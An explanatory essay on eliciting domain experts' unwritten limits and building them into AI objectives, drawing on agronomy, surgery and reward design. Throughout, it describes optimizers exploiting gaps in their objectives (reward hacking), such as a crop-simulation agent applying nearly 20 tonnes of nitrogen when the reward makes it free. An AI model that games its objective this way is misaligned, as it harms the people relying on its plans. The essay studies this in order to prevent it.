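# Turning domain experts' unwritten constraints into objectives for AI systems

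## What is a tacit constraint, and why does an optimizer break it?

Many AI systems are optimizers. Someone supplies an objective, which is a rule for scoring outcomes, and the system searches for the action or plan with the highest score. In fields such as farming, medicine and manufacturing, it takes a specialist to tell a good plan from a bad one, and specialists keep within many limits that they rarely write down. A tacit constraint is a limit that an expert respects in practice but has not written down, and may be unable to state when asked. Researchers call any procedure that gets such knowledge out of a person in a usable form elicitation. A small example, worked through by hand, shows why an optimizer needs this knowledge.

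### A wheat field with a missing limit

The case is illustrative and uses made-up numbers. A wheat field that receives N kilograms of nitrogen fertilizer per hectare yields 4000 + 40N − 0.1N² kilograms of grain per hectare. Grain sells at 0.20 per kilogram and nitrogen costs 1 per kilogram. Leaving other costs aside, profit per hectare is

0.20 × (4000 + 40N − 0.1N²) − N = 800 + 7N − 0.02N²

Each further kilogram of nitrogen adds about 7 − 0.04N to profit. This falls to zero at N = 175, where profit peaks at 1412.5, so an optimizer with this objective recommends 175.

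The agronomist who looks after the field never goes above 150, because beyond that the crop would fall over. The formula doesn't account for this, so the optimizer exceeds 150 to raise the calculated profit from 1400 at the limit to 1412.5, a gain of less than 1 percent.

Farmers call it lodging when a crop falls over like this. *An introduction to lodging in cereals*, from the UK's Agriculture and Horticulture Development Board (AHDB), lists excessive nitrogen among the causes and puts the yield loss at up to 75 percent when the crop falls around the time the ears emerge. *Regulation of Second Basal Internode Characteristics by Nitrogen Fertilizer Enhances Lodging Resistance*, a paper on winter wheat in northern China, puts the typical loss from slight lodging at 10 to 20 percent. In the example, the grain at 175 kilograms of nitrogen is worth about 1,590, so a 10 percent loss costs about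 159 and a 75 percent loss about 1,190. The extra nitrogen is therefore worth applying only if it raises the chance of the 10 percent loss by less than about 8 percentage points, or the chance of the 75 percent loss by less than about 1. An agronomist who stops at 150 kilograms is roughly judging that the added risk is larger than that, probably without doing the arithmetic.

Gains this small are common near an optimum. Pannell's *Flat Earth Economics* (2006) argued that even large departures from the best decision often make little difference to the payoff, which leaves a manager "flexibility to pursue factors not considered in the calculation of payoffs". A plain-language version of the argument, Pannell Discussions' *Thinking like an economist 24* (2006), gives a case from Western Australia in which the most profitable rate of lime is 2.7 tonnes per hectare, but anything from 1.8 to 4.3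 tonnes earns within 5 percent of the maximum. In the wheat example, the corresponding range is about 116 to 234 kilograms of nitrogen. A manager can use that slack to keep the crop upright, but an optimizer picks the most profitable rate however small the gain. Because the gain is small, adding the missing limit would reduce profit very little.

Whether the optimizer breaks the limit also depends on prices. Under this objective, the best rate is 200 minus five times the ratio of the nitrogen price to the grain price. If nitrogen cost 2 instead of 1, the optimizer would recommend exactly 150, and a test that year would show no conflict with the agronomist's limit. But the objective would still not include the limit, and the optimizer would exceed it as soon as nitrogen got cheaper.

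Real planning tools can be built in a similar way. Defra's *Planning your fertiliser and nutrient use* (2026), a post from the UK's agriculture ministry, describes a calculator that takes information from a farmer, such as the fertilizer price, grain price, crop type and a typical nitrogen rate, and estimates the most economical adjustment. The post does not list lodging among the inputs, and AHDB covers it in a separate calculator. This probably does little harm while a farmer consults both and makes the decision, and the farmer's "typical rate" may already reflect some caution about lodging. An automated system that made the decision instead would need the lodging limit in its objective or alongside it.

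### Why the unstated counts as permitted

An optimizer ranks plans by their scores. If breaking an unstated limit doesn't change the score, the chosen plan stays within the limit only by chance. If breaking it raises the score at all, the optimizer breaks it. More generally, Russell (2014) writes in *Of myths and moonshine* that a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values".

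Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a version of this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world, but the robot's objective includes only J of them, with J smaller than L. More of any attribute is better, but all of them draw on limited resources, and each has a minimum level. If the robot's optimization settles anywhere, it settles with every omitted attribute at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could reduce it slightly, spend the freed resources on an attribute in the objective, and score higher, so the optimization would not have settled.

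Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a recommender system with four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The designer values the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The best achievable sum is 20, with each attribute at 5. An optimizer given only revenue and engagement as its objective raises those two to about 7.1 each and lets diversity and well-being fall to zero, for a sum of about 14. The damage depends on how low the attributes can fall. Loosely, their second theorem is that the damage can grow without limit if at least one attribute can fall low enough and if moving far in any direction leads to a state of the world that is either impossible or undesirable.

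The wheat field is a milder case. Nitrogen costs money and its effect on yield tails off, so the optimizer stops at 175, before every stem is flat. Russell qualifies his claim with "often". *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that the claim is likely to hold when maximization drives the stated variables to values they would not otherwise take, but might not hold when they need only reach plausible ones. Even an objective that includes every attribute can be unsafe. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) extends Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's framework to an agent whose objective includes all the attributes people care about, and finds conditions under which that objective can still be catastrophic. Someone who adds "lodging" to the objective also has to get the weight and shape of its penalty about right.

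Economists study a related problem in contracts, which cannot specify what should happen in every circumstance. A human contractor fills many of the gaps from custom and common sense. Language models have learned from human text and can fill some gaps too, so they don't treat everything unstated as permitted. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested 16 models on 205 scenarios in which a simple request carried unstated requirements, such as respecting a privacy boundary or avoiding a catastrophic risk. The best model passed 48.3 percent. The results date from February 2026, and the current generation of models may well do better. But the scenarios were built so that a model could discover the requirements by exploring its surroundings, and a nitrogen ceiling that one agronomist applies to one field may not be discoverable that way.

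### Rewards, policies, and hard and soft limits

In reinforcement learning (RL), the objective is a reward function, which gives the system a number for each outcome. The system observes a situation, acts, receives a reward and faces a new situation, many times over and often in a simulator. It learns a policy, a rule that maps each situation to an action, and training adjusts the policy to raise the total reward over time. For the wheat field, the situation might include the growth stage, the soil nitrogen and the weather. The action would be the amount of fertilizer to spread that week, and the reward might be zero until harvest and then the season's profit. Reward hacking is when a system scores well on the stated reward in ways its designers did not want, such as by spreading 175 kilograms.

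A constraint is a condition that a plan must satisfy, whatever its score. A hard limit rules out every plan that breaks it, so with N ≤ 150 imposed, the optimizer in the example picks 150. A soft limit subtracts a penalty for violations, so the optimizer exceeds the limit when the gain is larger than the penalty. If the objective subtracts 0.5 for each kilogram above 150, the optimizer picks 162.5, because one more kilogram at 150 earns 1. A penalty of 1 or more holds it at 150. But if the price of grain then doubles to 0.40, an extra kilogram at 150 earns 3, and with a penalty of 1 the optimizer returns to 175. The penalty sets how much gain justifies each kilogram over the limit, and the right penalty changes with the rest of the objective.

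The agronomist's limit of 150 sounds like a hard constraint, but the biology behind it is gradual. *Improving Lodging Resistance*, a review of work on wheat and rice, reports an experiment by Crook and Ennos in which wheat roots were 17 percent and stems 20 percent more prone to lodging at about 240 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare than at 160. Those two figures show no sharp threshold. The limit also varies between fields. AHDB's *Management of lodging in winter wheat* starts from a variety's resistance rating and adds or subtracts points for soil nitrogen, sowing date and plant density, with a higher total meaning a lower risk. For example, a variety rated 7 scores only 2.5 for stem lodging when sown on nitrogen-rich soil (index 3) in mid-September at 350 plants per square metre, and AHDB advises delaying nitrogen and reducing it. On poorer soil (index 1), sown in mid-October at 250 plants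 per square metre, the same variety scores 8.5, and the advice is only to delay. A programmer who applied "never above 150" to every field would make the limit too loose in some and too tight in others.

Most chatbots get part of their objective from people's judgements, through reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers have a language model trained to predict text write two or more answers to the same request, and ask people which is better. They use many of these choices to train a second model, the reward model, to give preferred answers higher scores. They usually assume that the chance of a person preferring one answer to another depends on the difference between the two scores. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model towards answers with high scores, normally with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. The resulting objective can have the same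 gaps as one written by hand, because a limit gets into the reward model only if it affected somebody's choices. A rater with no farming experience, shown two fertilizer plans, might well choose the more profitable one even if it broke a limit that a farmer would notice.

### Three reasons a limit goes unwritten

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, who wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell." The sociologist Harry Collins later argued that the term covers three different things, which he calls relational, somatic and collective tacit knowledge. The type affects whether someone specifying an objective can learn what they need by asking the expert. The farming and clinical examples below are not from Collins.

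Relational tacit knowledge could be stated but hasn't been. Collins writes in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge* that it is tacit "for no deep reason". Someone may be keeping a secret, or may not realize what the other person needs to hear, which he calls "mismatched saliences". A farmer does not tell the software company that the contractor's heavy spreader cannot cross a certain bridge, because everyone on the farm already knows. A surgeon keeps long operations off Friday afternoons because the ward has no physiotherapist at weekends, but does not mention this to the people building a scheduling system. Nobody asks them about these constraints, although either could explain theirs in one sentence.

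Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the body, and the standard example is knowing how to ride a bicycle. An agronomist crumbles some soil in one hand and decides that the ground is too wet for a tractor. An anaesthetist stops advancing a needle when the resistance changes. Trained perception seems similarly hard to put into words, as when a doctor looks at a patient from the doorway and decides against sending them home. Experts asked for the rule in such cases may offer one, but it may not be the rule they follow. Collins thinks that this kind of knowledge can in principle be made explicit. Interviews may be a poor way to do that, and measurement a better one.

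Collective tacit knowledge exists in a group's shared practice. Collins gives the example of a master baker. A machine can do much of the baker's work, but judging how far a loaf may depart from the ideal depends on what the surrounding society accepts. In farming, the collective part might be how close to a neighbour's beehives a decent farmer will spray, and in what wind. In a hospital, it might be the point at which further treatment of a frail and dying patient becomes too much. Collins sees no way, given current knowledge, to make this kind of tacit knowledge fully explicit. It also changes with the group's standards, so a limit that someone wrote down correctly ten years ago may be wrong today.

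Collins adds that the three kinds mostly occur together and feel the same to a person who lacks the knowledge. The nitrogen limit shows how they can combine. AHDB has published the general rule that too much nitrogen makes a crop lodge, or fall over, so leaving it out of a profit formula is a case of mismatched saliences. Seeing in April that a particular crop is already too thick is closer to the somatic kind. Local custom partly determines how much risk of lodging a prudent farmer should accept. One interview question could recover the general rule but miss the farmer's judgment of the crop and the local custom.

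### The knowledge acquisition bottleneck

AI researchers ran into this when they built the first expert systems, programs that reason from rules supplied by specialists. In *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, Feigenbaum (1977) described his Stanford group's work since 1965 and argued that a program's power comes mainly from its specialist knowledge and only secondarily from its inference method. He wrote that much of an expert's knowledge stays private because the expert is unable to share it: "He knows more than he is aware of knowing." He called acquiring this knowledge "the bottleneck problem", and other researchers adopted the term. By 1986 the problem had its own workshop, whose founders planned for about 40 specialists and received some 120 papers.

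Feigenbaum's remedy for the bottleneck was to have a second person, the knowledge engineer, work through many specific problems with the expert. One result was PUFF, a program that diagnosed lung disorders from breathing tests at a medical center in San Francisco. Its 55 rules appeared in no textbook. The engineers drew them out of one lung physiologist using 100 carefully chosen cases, adding rules as they emerged and running new cases to find errors. The expert was sometimes surprised or frustrated by gaps in the rules so far and by the wrong diagnoses that followed logically from them. The process took less than 50 hours of the expert's time. On 150 new cases, the program's diagnoses agreed with expert diagnoses between about 90 and 100 percent of the time, depending on the disease and on how strictly the team counted a match on severity.

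PUFF had a narrow task, and each of its diagnoses could be compared with an expert's. An optimizer's plan often has no correct answer to compare it with, and a plan that breaks an unstated limit can look like an improvement. Still, one of the Stanford tools, TEIRESIAS, carries over well. It was a companion to the group's program for diagnosing infections. When an expert rejected a diagnosis, TEIRESIAS went back through the chain of reasoning until the expert pointed to the faulty step, then helped to repair the rule or add a new one. It relied on the expert's ability to spot a mistake, which may be more common than the ability to list rules in advance. Plant managers, for instance, recognize violations of their limits more easily than they list the limits. The same method for the wheat field would be to show the agronomist the figure of 175 and ask what is wrong with it before anyone spreads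 the fertilizer.

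## How much of their knowledge can experts state when asked?

The agronomist in the wheat example could probably name the ceiling of 150 kilograms if someone asked about lodging. But the person building the optimizer may never have heard of lodging, and is more likely to ask how the agronomist decides on fertilizer. Experts give incomplete answers to general questions like that. Some of the best measurements of how much they leave out come from surgery, where trainees depend on what experts tell them.

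### What surgeons leave out

Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008), in *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, filmed three colorectal surgeons teaching a colonoscopy to junior trainees. They told the surgeons to think aloud and to be as thorough as possible. They then interviewed each surgeon in detail, drew up a checklist of 26 steps and a list of decision points, and went back to the films to see what the surgeons had covered. One surgeon had explained how to do 50 percent of the steps, another 30 percent and the third 26 percent. For decision points the figures were 43, 25 and 38 percent. The surgeons did better, at 61, 46 and 50 percent of steps, when they got credit for mentioning what to do without explaining how. (Sullivan and colleagues give the number of decision points as both 14 and 16. Sixteen fits the results better, since no whole number of points out of 14 makes 25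 percent.)

The percentages depend on what counts as a complete list. Sullivan and colleagues found no accepted list for the procedure, so a single analyst built one from the interviews with the same three surgeons. The study therefore measures how much more experts say under close questioning than when they teach. Knowledge that none of the three could put into words in either setting isn't on the list, so it can't count as omitted. Some of the omissions are probably harmless, since the checklist includes obtaining consent and checking that the equipment works, which a surgeon might not think worth saying. But the decision points also include judging how hard one can push the scope without causing harm, which is the kind of limit an optimizer would need.

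A later study, *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014), again used film of three experts, this time teaching a cricothyrotomy, an emergency cut through the front of the neck to open an airway. Its "gold standard" list of 46 items was more independent because three other surgeons helped build it. While teaching, the experts left out an average of 71 percent of the clinical knowledge, 51 percent of the actions and 73 percent of the decisions. They explained how to perform an action only 13 percent of the time. In the interviews that followed, they described 44 percent of the items without prompting and 66 percent with it, which still left about a third unsaid.

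Clark, Pugh and colleagues (2012), in *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*, compared three ways of asking ten trauma surgeons how to insert a temporary shunt in the femoral artery, the main artery of the thigh. Four surgeons described the procedure from memory, five had instruments and visual aids in front of them, and one, chosen at random, had a structured interview. An eleventh surgeon approved the resulting interview protocol. The surgeons working from memory omitted nearly 70 percent of the necessary decision steps, and the description from the structured interview was about 70 percent more complete and accurate than the others. Because only one surgeon had the structured interview, the study can't show whether the difference came from the method or the surgeon.

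These samples are too small to give a rate for experts in general. The colonoscopy figures of 50, 30 and 26 percent give a 95 percent confidence interval of about 3 to 67 percent for the average surgeon. The studies also aren't fully independent. Clark and Sullivan worked on both the 2008 and 2012 papers, and the 2014 study used films from the university where Sullivan's team worked. Even so, other writers now repeat the numbers as general facts. *Critical design choices in healthcare simulation education* (Frerejean, van Merriënboer and colleagues, 2023) states that clinical experts who teach recall only about 30 percent of their automated decisions and strategies. *An Opportunity for Cognitive Task Analysis in Neonatal Resuscitation* likewise puts typical omissions at about 70 percent.

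The studies better support the more modest claim that capable experts who were trying to be thorough left out a good deal that they or their colleagues could state under questioning. Much of what they left out concerned how to act and when to choose differently. Someone specifying an objective should expect similar omissions in a plant manager's first account of how to run the plant, though no one has shown that the share left out is 70 percent for plant managers or agronomists.

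### Interviewing about a real case

The structured interviews in these studies are forms of cognitive task analysis, a family of methods for finding out what an expert notices, judges and decides during a task. Yates and Feldon (2011) counted more than 100 of these methods in *Advancing the practice of cognitive task analysis*. Most replace the general question with a particular one. Sullivan's team, for example, replayed the film and asked the surgeons what they were deciding at each point.

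*Task analysis method for procedural training curriculum development* (Riggle, Wadman and colleagues, 2013) lists the questions used to interview doctors about inserting a catheter into a central vein. For each step on the film, the interviewer asked what information had led the doctor to take that action, what could happen as a result, and what each outcome would mean. The interviewer then asked which other actions had been possible, why the doctor preferred this one, and what further information would have helped. The question about rejected alternatives is especially useful for finding constraints, because experts often keep within a limit by not doing something, which a film or a log of actions doesn't show.

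When there is no film, the interviewer can ask the expert to recall a real event. Gary Klein and colleagues developed the critical decision method in the 1980s, in studies of fire commanders. The interviewer asks for a difficult case in which the expert made the decisions, because limits seldom affect decisions in routine cases. The expert tells the story once without interruption. The two then build a timeline and check it for errors. *Protocols for Cognitive Task Analysis* (Hoffman, 2005) gives a shortened version that starts from the expert's most recent problem. Once the timeline is settled, the interviewer asks, for each entry, what information the expert used, where it came from, what the expert did with it and how the case compared with typical ones.

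The full method ends with "what if" questions, which change one fact about the case at a time. Suppose the agronomist describes a spring when the wheat was already thick and they decided not to apply the last dose of nitrogen. The interviewer could ask what they would have done if the variety had shorter, stiffer straw, or if the nitrogen had been free. If the agronomist would still have held back with free nitrogen, the limit doesn't depend on the price of fertilizer and needs to stay in force when that price falls.

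In an example from Hoffman, a weather forecaster predicted when fog would lift by looking towards the city centre and counting the visible floors of the buildings. If the tenth floor was still hidden at ten in the morning, planes would not take off until after lunch. The variable is the highest visible floor, a proxy for the depth of clear air under the fog, and the threshold is the tenth floor at ten o'clock. A scheduling program could use the forecaster's answer as a constraint and plan no departures before one if the tenth floor is hidden at ten.

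A "what if" question would bring out the exception. Suppose (this exchange is invented) the interviewer asked about a morning when a strong wind was due at eleven, and the forecaster replied that the fog would then clear early. The rule would now apply only when no such wind was due, and the interviewer could then ask how strong the wind must be. The program also needs a way to observe the variable. If nobody is there to count floors, an engineer has to find an instrument reading that corresponds to the tenth floor and check that the rule still works with it.

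Hoffman remarks that a formal operating procedure would be unlikely to include such a rule, and that practitioners often depart from official practice. Experts therefore have a reason to keep quiet about some of their limits that they could easily state. This also helps explain why Hoffman counts building rapport among the aims of the first interview. One of the suggested questions asks for occasions when the expert's judgment conflicted with the data or the equipment. This could be a good question for someone building an optimizer, because the answer describes a case where following the numbers would have been a mistake.

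Sullivan and colleagues cite an estimate that capturing one hour of focused expertise takes 30 to 35 hours of work, and they spent about 30 hours on their own analysis. *Joint EAES-SAGES framework for developing procedure-specific surgical quality assessment tools* calls for a longer process, typically three to six months with either more than 15 experts or interviews that continue until they yield nothing new. By contrast, Riggle and colleagues interviewed only one doctor, for two and a half hours. They also sent others a written questionnaire, which got 13 usable replies, and had three more doctors check the result in under half an hour each. Their final list had 29 steps and 39 decision points.

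The questionnaire added no steps but supplied most of the decision points. In that study, one expert and the published literature were enough to establish the steps, but finding the decision points took many more experts. Limits mostly belong with the decision points, so an engineer who stops interviewing when the list of steps stops growing will probably stop too soon. More experts will also bring more disagreement. *Adapting Cognitive Task Analysis Methods for Use in a Large Sample Simulation* reports, from 64 interviews with anesthesiologists, that they interpreted and managed the same case differently. Surgical researchers have usually merged such accounts into one consensus document, according to the meta-analysis *Cognitive task analysis-based training in surgery*. Merging can easily remove a limit that only one expert observes.

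### Putting a number on an uncertain threshold

An interview may establish that a limit exists but not what it is. For example, an agronomist may be sure that too much nitrogen makes wheat fall over, but unsure how much is too much in a particular field. Statisticians have developed ways to ask experts for an estimate of such a number and how uncertain they are about it.

In the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, by Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley, the facilitator first defines the quantity so that it could in principle be measured. Here it might be the nitrogen rate at which a tenth of this crop would lodge in the coming season. The facilitator asks for the lowest and highest plausible values before any central estimate, because people who start from a best guess tend to stay too close to it. The agronomist then gives a median, which they think the threshold is equally likely to be above or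 below, and quartiles, which split each half into two equally likely ranges. If there are several experts, each writes down their answers privately before they discuss their reasons. The group then tries to agree on what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion.

Suppose the agronomist gives a plausible range of 120 to 220 kilograms, a median of 165, and quartiles of 150 and 180. The facilitator would point out that these answers imply a one in four chance that the threshold is below 150, the ceiling the agronomist actually uses. The agronomist might accept that risk or decide that the lower quartile was wrong. Either way, the exercise separates the agronomist's belief about wheat from their tolerance for risk, which the ceiling of 150 had combined. An engineer who fitted a normal curve to the answers and wanted only a 5 percent chance of crossing the threshold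 would set the limit at about 128 kilograms. In the earlier formula, that limit reduces the calculated profit by about 3 percent from its maximum.

People's probabilities are often overconfident, and Roger Cooke's classical model tests for this directly. The analyst mixes in "seed" questions, usually ten or more, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know but the expert does not. For the agronomist these could be lodging results from trial plots. For each question the expert gives a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile. The three numbers divide the possible answers into four bins, which should catch 5, 45, 45 and 5 percent of the true values if the expert is well calibrated. With N seed questions, an observed share s in each bin and an expected share p, the analyst adds up over the four bins

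2N × Σ s ln(s/p)

The calibration score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a total at least this large by chance. The approximation uses a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. On ten seed questions, an expert with one true value below the 5th percentile, one above the 95th and four between each of those percentiles and the median scores about 0.83. An expert whose ranges are too narrow, with three true values below, three above and two on each side of the median within the range, scores about 0.002. The model also measures how informative each expert's ranges are, so experts gain little by giving very wide ones. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if the calibration score is below a cut-off. A cut-off of 0.05 would give the second expert no weight.

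The Sheffield approach normally relies on careful facilitation instead of such scoring. Cooke's scores are more objective, but ten questions is a small sample, and the weights help only if skill on the seed questions carries over to the question of interest. Researchers still disagree about how well that skill carries over. Neither method will reveal a limit that nobody has mentioned. For example, an expert who is very well calibrated on lodging may still forget to say that the spreader can't cross the bridge.

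### Language models as interviewers

Since interviews take so much skilled labour, researchers have tried using language models as interviewers. Most of this work is about software, where an analyst interviews a client to find out what a program should do. In *LLMREI* (Korn, Gorsch and Vogelsang, 2025), GPT-4o conducted 33 interviews with people, mostly computer science students, who played the owner of a hair salon or a ski resort. With a three-sentence prompt, the model drew out about 61 percent of the scenarios' requirements fully and another 13 percent partly. A long prompt with detailed interviewing guidelines did worse on this measure. The model made about as many interviewing mistakes as students with some training. But the participants had just read a description of their supposed business, so the study tested whether the model asked about things they could readily state.

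Models did worse in a larger and stricter test. In *REQELICITGYM* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2026), seven models interviewed a simulated client about 101 websites. The client, played by another language model, revealed a hidden requirement only when a question was relevant to it. The best interviewer, DeepSeek V3.2, uncovered 32 percent of the hidden requirements. GPT-5.2 used nearly all of its 20 permitted turns and uncovered 13 percent. Claude Opus 4.5 stopped after about six turns, having uncovered 8 percent. Letting the models reason before each question made the questions more efficient but did not reliably raise the share of requirements uncovered. The models found some requirements about content and interaction, but almost none about visual style.

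The simulated client had every answer in writing, so most of these failures must come from questions that the interviewer didn't ask. A question as simple as "what colours do you want?" would have recovered some of the missing style requirements. The models in the test are no longer the latest, and newer ones may ask better questions. A fixed agenda also helps. *From Chat to Interview* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2026), by largely the same team, describes an interviewer called OntoAgent that works through a tree of topics compiled from earlier requirements documents. The paper reports that OntoAgent improved the share of requirements uncovered on the same benchmark by up to 33 percent. However, the tree's three main branches are interaction, content and style, the same categories into which the benchmark sorts its hidden requirements. A tree built for a new field would not match the hidden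 requirements so closely, and one compiled from documents is least likely to cover the limits that nobody writes down.

*Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts* (Zuin, Mastelini and colleagues, 2025) addresses the different problem of finding out who in a company knows what. Its agent questioned employees about a table of data, spoke to colleagues they recommended, and criticized its own draft description after each exchange. It recovered the complete description in 94.9 percent of 864 simulations. Language models also played the employees, some of whom knew particular facts about the table while others knew nothing about it. The result suggests that an agent can piece together knowledge that is scattered but easy to state. It has little bearing on knowledge that is hard to state, such as an anaesthetist's sense of when to stop advancing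 a needle.

### Explanations drawn from what experts do

Researchers can also use a language model to infer experts' thinking from their decisions, without interviewing them. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, tried this with mathematics tutoring. They used real conversations in which a child makes a mistake, each with one reply from a novice tutor and another from an expert teacher. Earlier researchers had interviewed four expert tutors about such cases and developed a three-step framework: infer the type of error, choose a strategy and identify the intention behind it. Cho and colleagues gave 320 of the conversations to GPT-4o and asked it to extract the experts' thinking process. The version they later showed to novices had eight steps, including acknowledging the student's effort, asking probing questions and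 ending with encouragement.

They then compared the two sets of guidance in two experiments. In the first, GPT-4o used each set to respond to mistakes in 122 new conversations, and also graded the responses from 0 to 10 for usefulness, caring and sounding human. Responses based on the model's steps scored 0.25 points higher on average than those based on the interview framework. In the second, 456 people with no experience of tutoring mathematics wrote replies, which were scored only for usefulness and caring. Without guidance, they scored 0.84 points below the experts. With the interview framework, they scored 0.43 points below, and with the model's steps they scored about the same as the experts. When Claude Haiku 4.5 or Sonnet 4.5 did all the tasks in the first experiment, responses based on the model's steps again scored higher. With the much weaker Claude 3 Haiku, those based on the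 interview framework scored higher.

The model's steps scored higher than the interview framework mainly on tone. Their advantage for caring was 0.45 points in the first experiment and 0.82 in the second, while the differences in usefulness were not statistically significant in either. The format of the guidance may explain some of this. The interview framework offers encouragement as one option among many, whereas the model's steps start with acknowledging the student's effort. About 60 percent of the replies written with those steps opened with a phrase such as "Good try". Cho and colleagues also tested two sheets of general teaching tips from university websites, which had nothing to do with these experts. The tips did about as well overall as the model's steps, but the steps produced more useful answers, by 0.40 and 0.60 points, so the conversations probably contributed something specific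 to mathematics.

The title claims that models can explain experts, which is a stronger claim than that their guidance is useful. A faithful explanation describes what drives the experts' decisions. The eight steps may not do this, because answers based on them outscored the experts' own replies by 0.68 points. If the steps only described what the experts do, one might expect answers of about the same quality. The steps could still be faithful, since a correct rule applied every time can beat an expert who applies it unevenly, and the scores for the model's answers did vary less. The examples are stronger evidence against faithfulness. When a child calls a five-sided shape an octagon, the expert praises the try, says that an octagon has eight sides and gives the prefix for five, but doesn't ask a probing question, invite the child to try again or close with encouragement. The eight steps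 don't specify when an expert leaves most of them out, which is the information that matters most in a constraint.

As evidence of real learning, Cho and colleagues report that the guidance was poor and unstable when the model saw only one to three conversations, and improved with more. This shows that the steps depend on the data, but they could still misdescribe the experts. A more direct test would be whether the steps help someone predict an expert's reply to a new mistake. A stricter test would change a detail that should matter according to the steps and check whether the expert's reply changes too. Interviews need the same tests, because an expert's own account may be a plausible story made up afterwards. The evidence for cognitive task analysis is also mostly about usefulness. *An Opportunity for Cognitive Task Analysis in Neonatal Resuscitation* cites a meta-analysis in which instruction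 based on it had a large effect, about 0.87 standard deviations.

A useful explanation may be enough for training a tutor, but an optimizer will act on it in conditions that the expert's records don't cover. Suppose a model trained on ten years of the agronomist's decisions infers that the agronomist stops at 150 kilograms to save money, when the real reason is to prevent lodging (the crop falling over). Both explanations fit the records and give the same advice in ordinary years, but if nitrogen becomes cheap, an optimizer with the wrong one will spread more of it. Formal methods for inferring limits from behaviour face the same ambiguity. The engineer can resolve it by asking the agronomist what would happen if the nitrogen were free.

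## How well do hand-written reward functions capture expert judgement?

The most direct way to put an expert's stated limit into the objective is for a programmer to write the reward function by hand, with a weighted term for each thing the expert cares about. Researchers have done this for crops and for intensive care, and the resulting formulas are short enough to compare with what a specialist would want.

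### Rewards for simulated crops

Learning by trial and error takes far more growing seasons than any farm can offer, so researchers train on crop models, which simulate growth from the weather, the soil and the farmer's actions. Overweg, Berghuijs and Athanasiadis (2021), in *CropGym*, built such a training environment for Dutch winter wheat. Each week the system picks a nitrogen dose between 0 and 120 kilograms per hectare, in steps of 20. Its reward for the week, in kilograms per hectare, is

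(grain growth) − (grain growth without any fertilizer) − β × (fertilizer applied)

Over a season the weekly growth figures add up to the final yield, so the total reward is the extra grain the fertilizer produced, minus β times the amount of fertilizer. The weight β is therefore the amount of extra grain that each kilogram of fertilizer must produce to be worth applying. A β of about 1 matched Dutch prices at the time, and Overweg and colleagues raised it to 10 to discourage pollution. With β at 10, the trained system scored higher in three of four test years than the usual Dutch practice of three 60-kilogram doses.

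In the made-up wheat field from earlier, a β of 1 gives 195 kilograms and a β of 10 gives exactly 150. The second figure matches the agronomist's ceiling only by coincidence, as happened when nitrogen doubled in price, because this reward ignores losses at harvest.

A newer simulator covers 25 crops. Solow, Saisubramanian and Fern (2025), in *WOFOSTGym*, let users write any reward they like and give this example:

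Yield − C × (fertilizer + irrigation)

Fertilizer is measured in kilograms per hectare and irrigation in centimetres. The single constant C therefore penalizes a kilogram of fertilizer as much as a centimetre of water, which weighs 100 tonnes on a hectare. A user would need to set a separate penalty for each.

An agronomist would find much else missing from both formulas. Neither accounts for the damage from driving a spreader over soil too wet to carry it, the labour of driving it, or the risk of spraying in the wrong wind. The first gap is easy to fill because CropGym calculates soil moisture, so a programmer could get a threshold from the agronomist and forbid fertilizing above it. But CropGym's weather data don't include wind, and it doesn't simulate how many workers are free that week. A reward can only use what the simulator calculates, so a programmer would have to extend the simulator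 before adding those limits.

### What happens when a price changes

In *Optimizing Crop Management with Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, Tao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) trained systems to fertilize and irrigate simulated maize in Florida under five reward functions, and compared the systems with a growing guide written by local experts.

| Reward used in training | Nitrogen (kg/ha) | Irrigation (L/m²) | Nitrate leached (kg/ha) | Yield (kg/ha) |
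|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | 200 | 120 | 36 | 10,852 |
| Profit, water free | 200 | 732 | 59 | 11,244 |
| Profit, nitrogen free | 19,920 | 108 | 6,205 | 10,865 |
| Profit, nitrogen price doubled | 160 | 102 | 35 | 10,358 |
| Yield less inputs and leaching | 200 | 138 | 39 | 10,926 |
| None (experts' growing guide) | 360 | 394 | 213 | 10,772 |

With nitrogen free, the system applied nearly 20 tonnes per hectare, equal to the largest permitted daily dose on about 124 days. Any agronomist would reject this plan, which raised the yield by only 13 kilograms compared with the ordinary profit reward. Nothing in training discouraged the excess, because the nitrogen cost nothing and did little harm to the simulated crop.

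In Tao and colleagues' study, the system trained on a reward with a leaching penalty leached slightly more nitrate than the one trained on profit alone. It even scored slightly lower on the leaching reward itself (1,651 against 1,673). These differences may be due to chance, because the study evaluated only one trained policy per reward. But the price of nitrogen was already keeping leaching low, so the penalty could reduce it only slightly further. Anyone who adds a reward term for an expert's concern should check that it changes the plan in the cases the expert worries about.

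### Seasonal limits and the price of information

Solow and colleagues tested limits more directly. They rewarded yield and subtracted a penalty larger than a whole season's yield if the system used more than 80 kilograms of fertilizer per hectare or 40 centimetres of water. The trained systems received more reward on average than a simple rule that applied fertilizer and water until it reached the limits.

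They had less success with nutrient runoff, which happens when rain or irrigation falls on fertilizer lying on the surface. In a potato field with a penalty of 10,000 for runoff, the system still caused some days of runoff on average over 15 seasons, even when it could observe both the rainfall and the fertilizer on the ground. Hiding either made things worse. The system decides how much fertilizer to use in a season, but whether fertilizer runs off also depends on weather it can't foresee. Many of an agronomist's limits likewise depend partly on things outside the system's control, and a penalty only lowers the system's reward when it breaks them.

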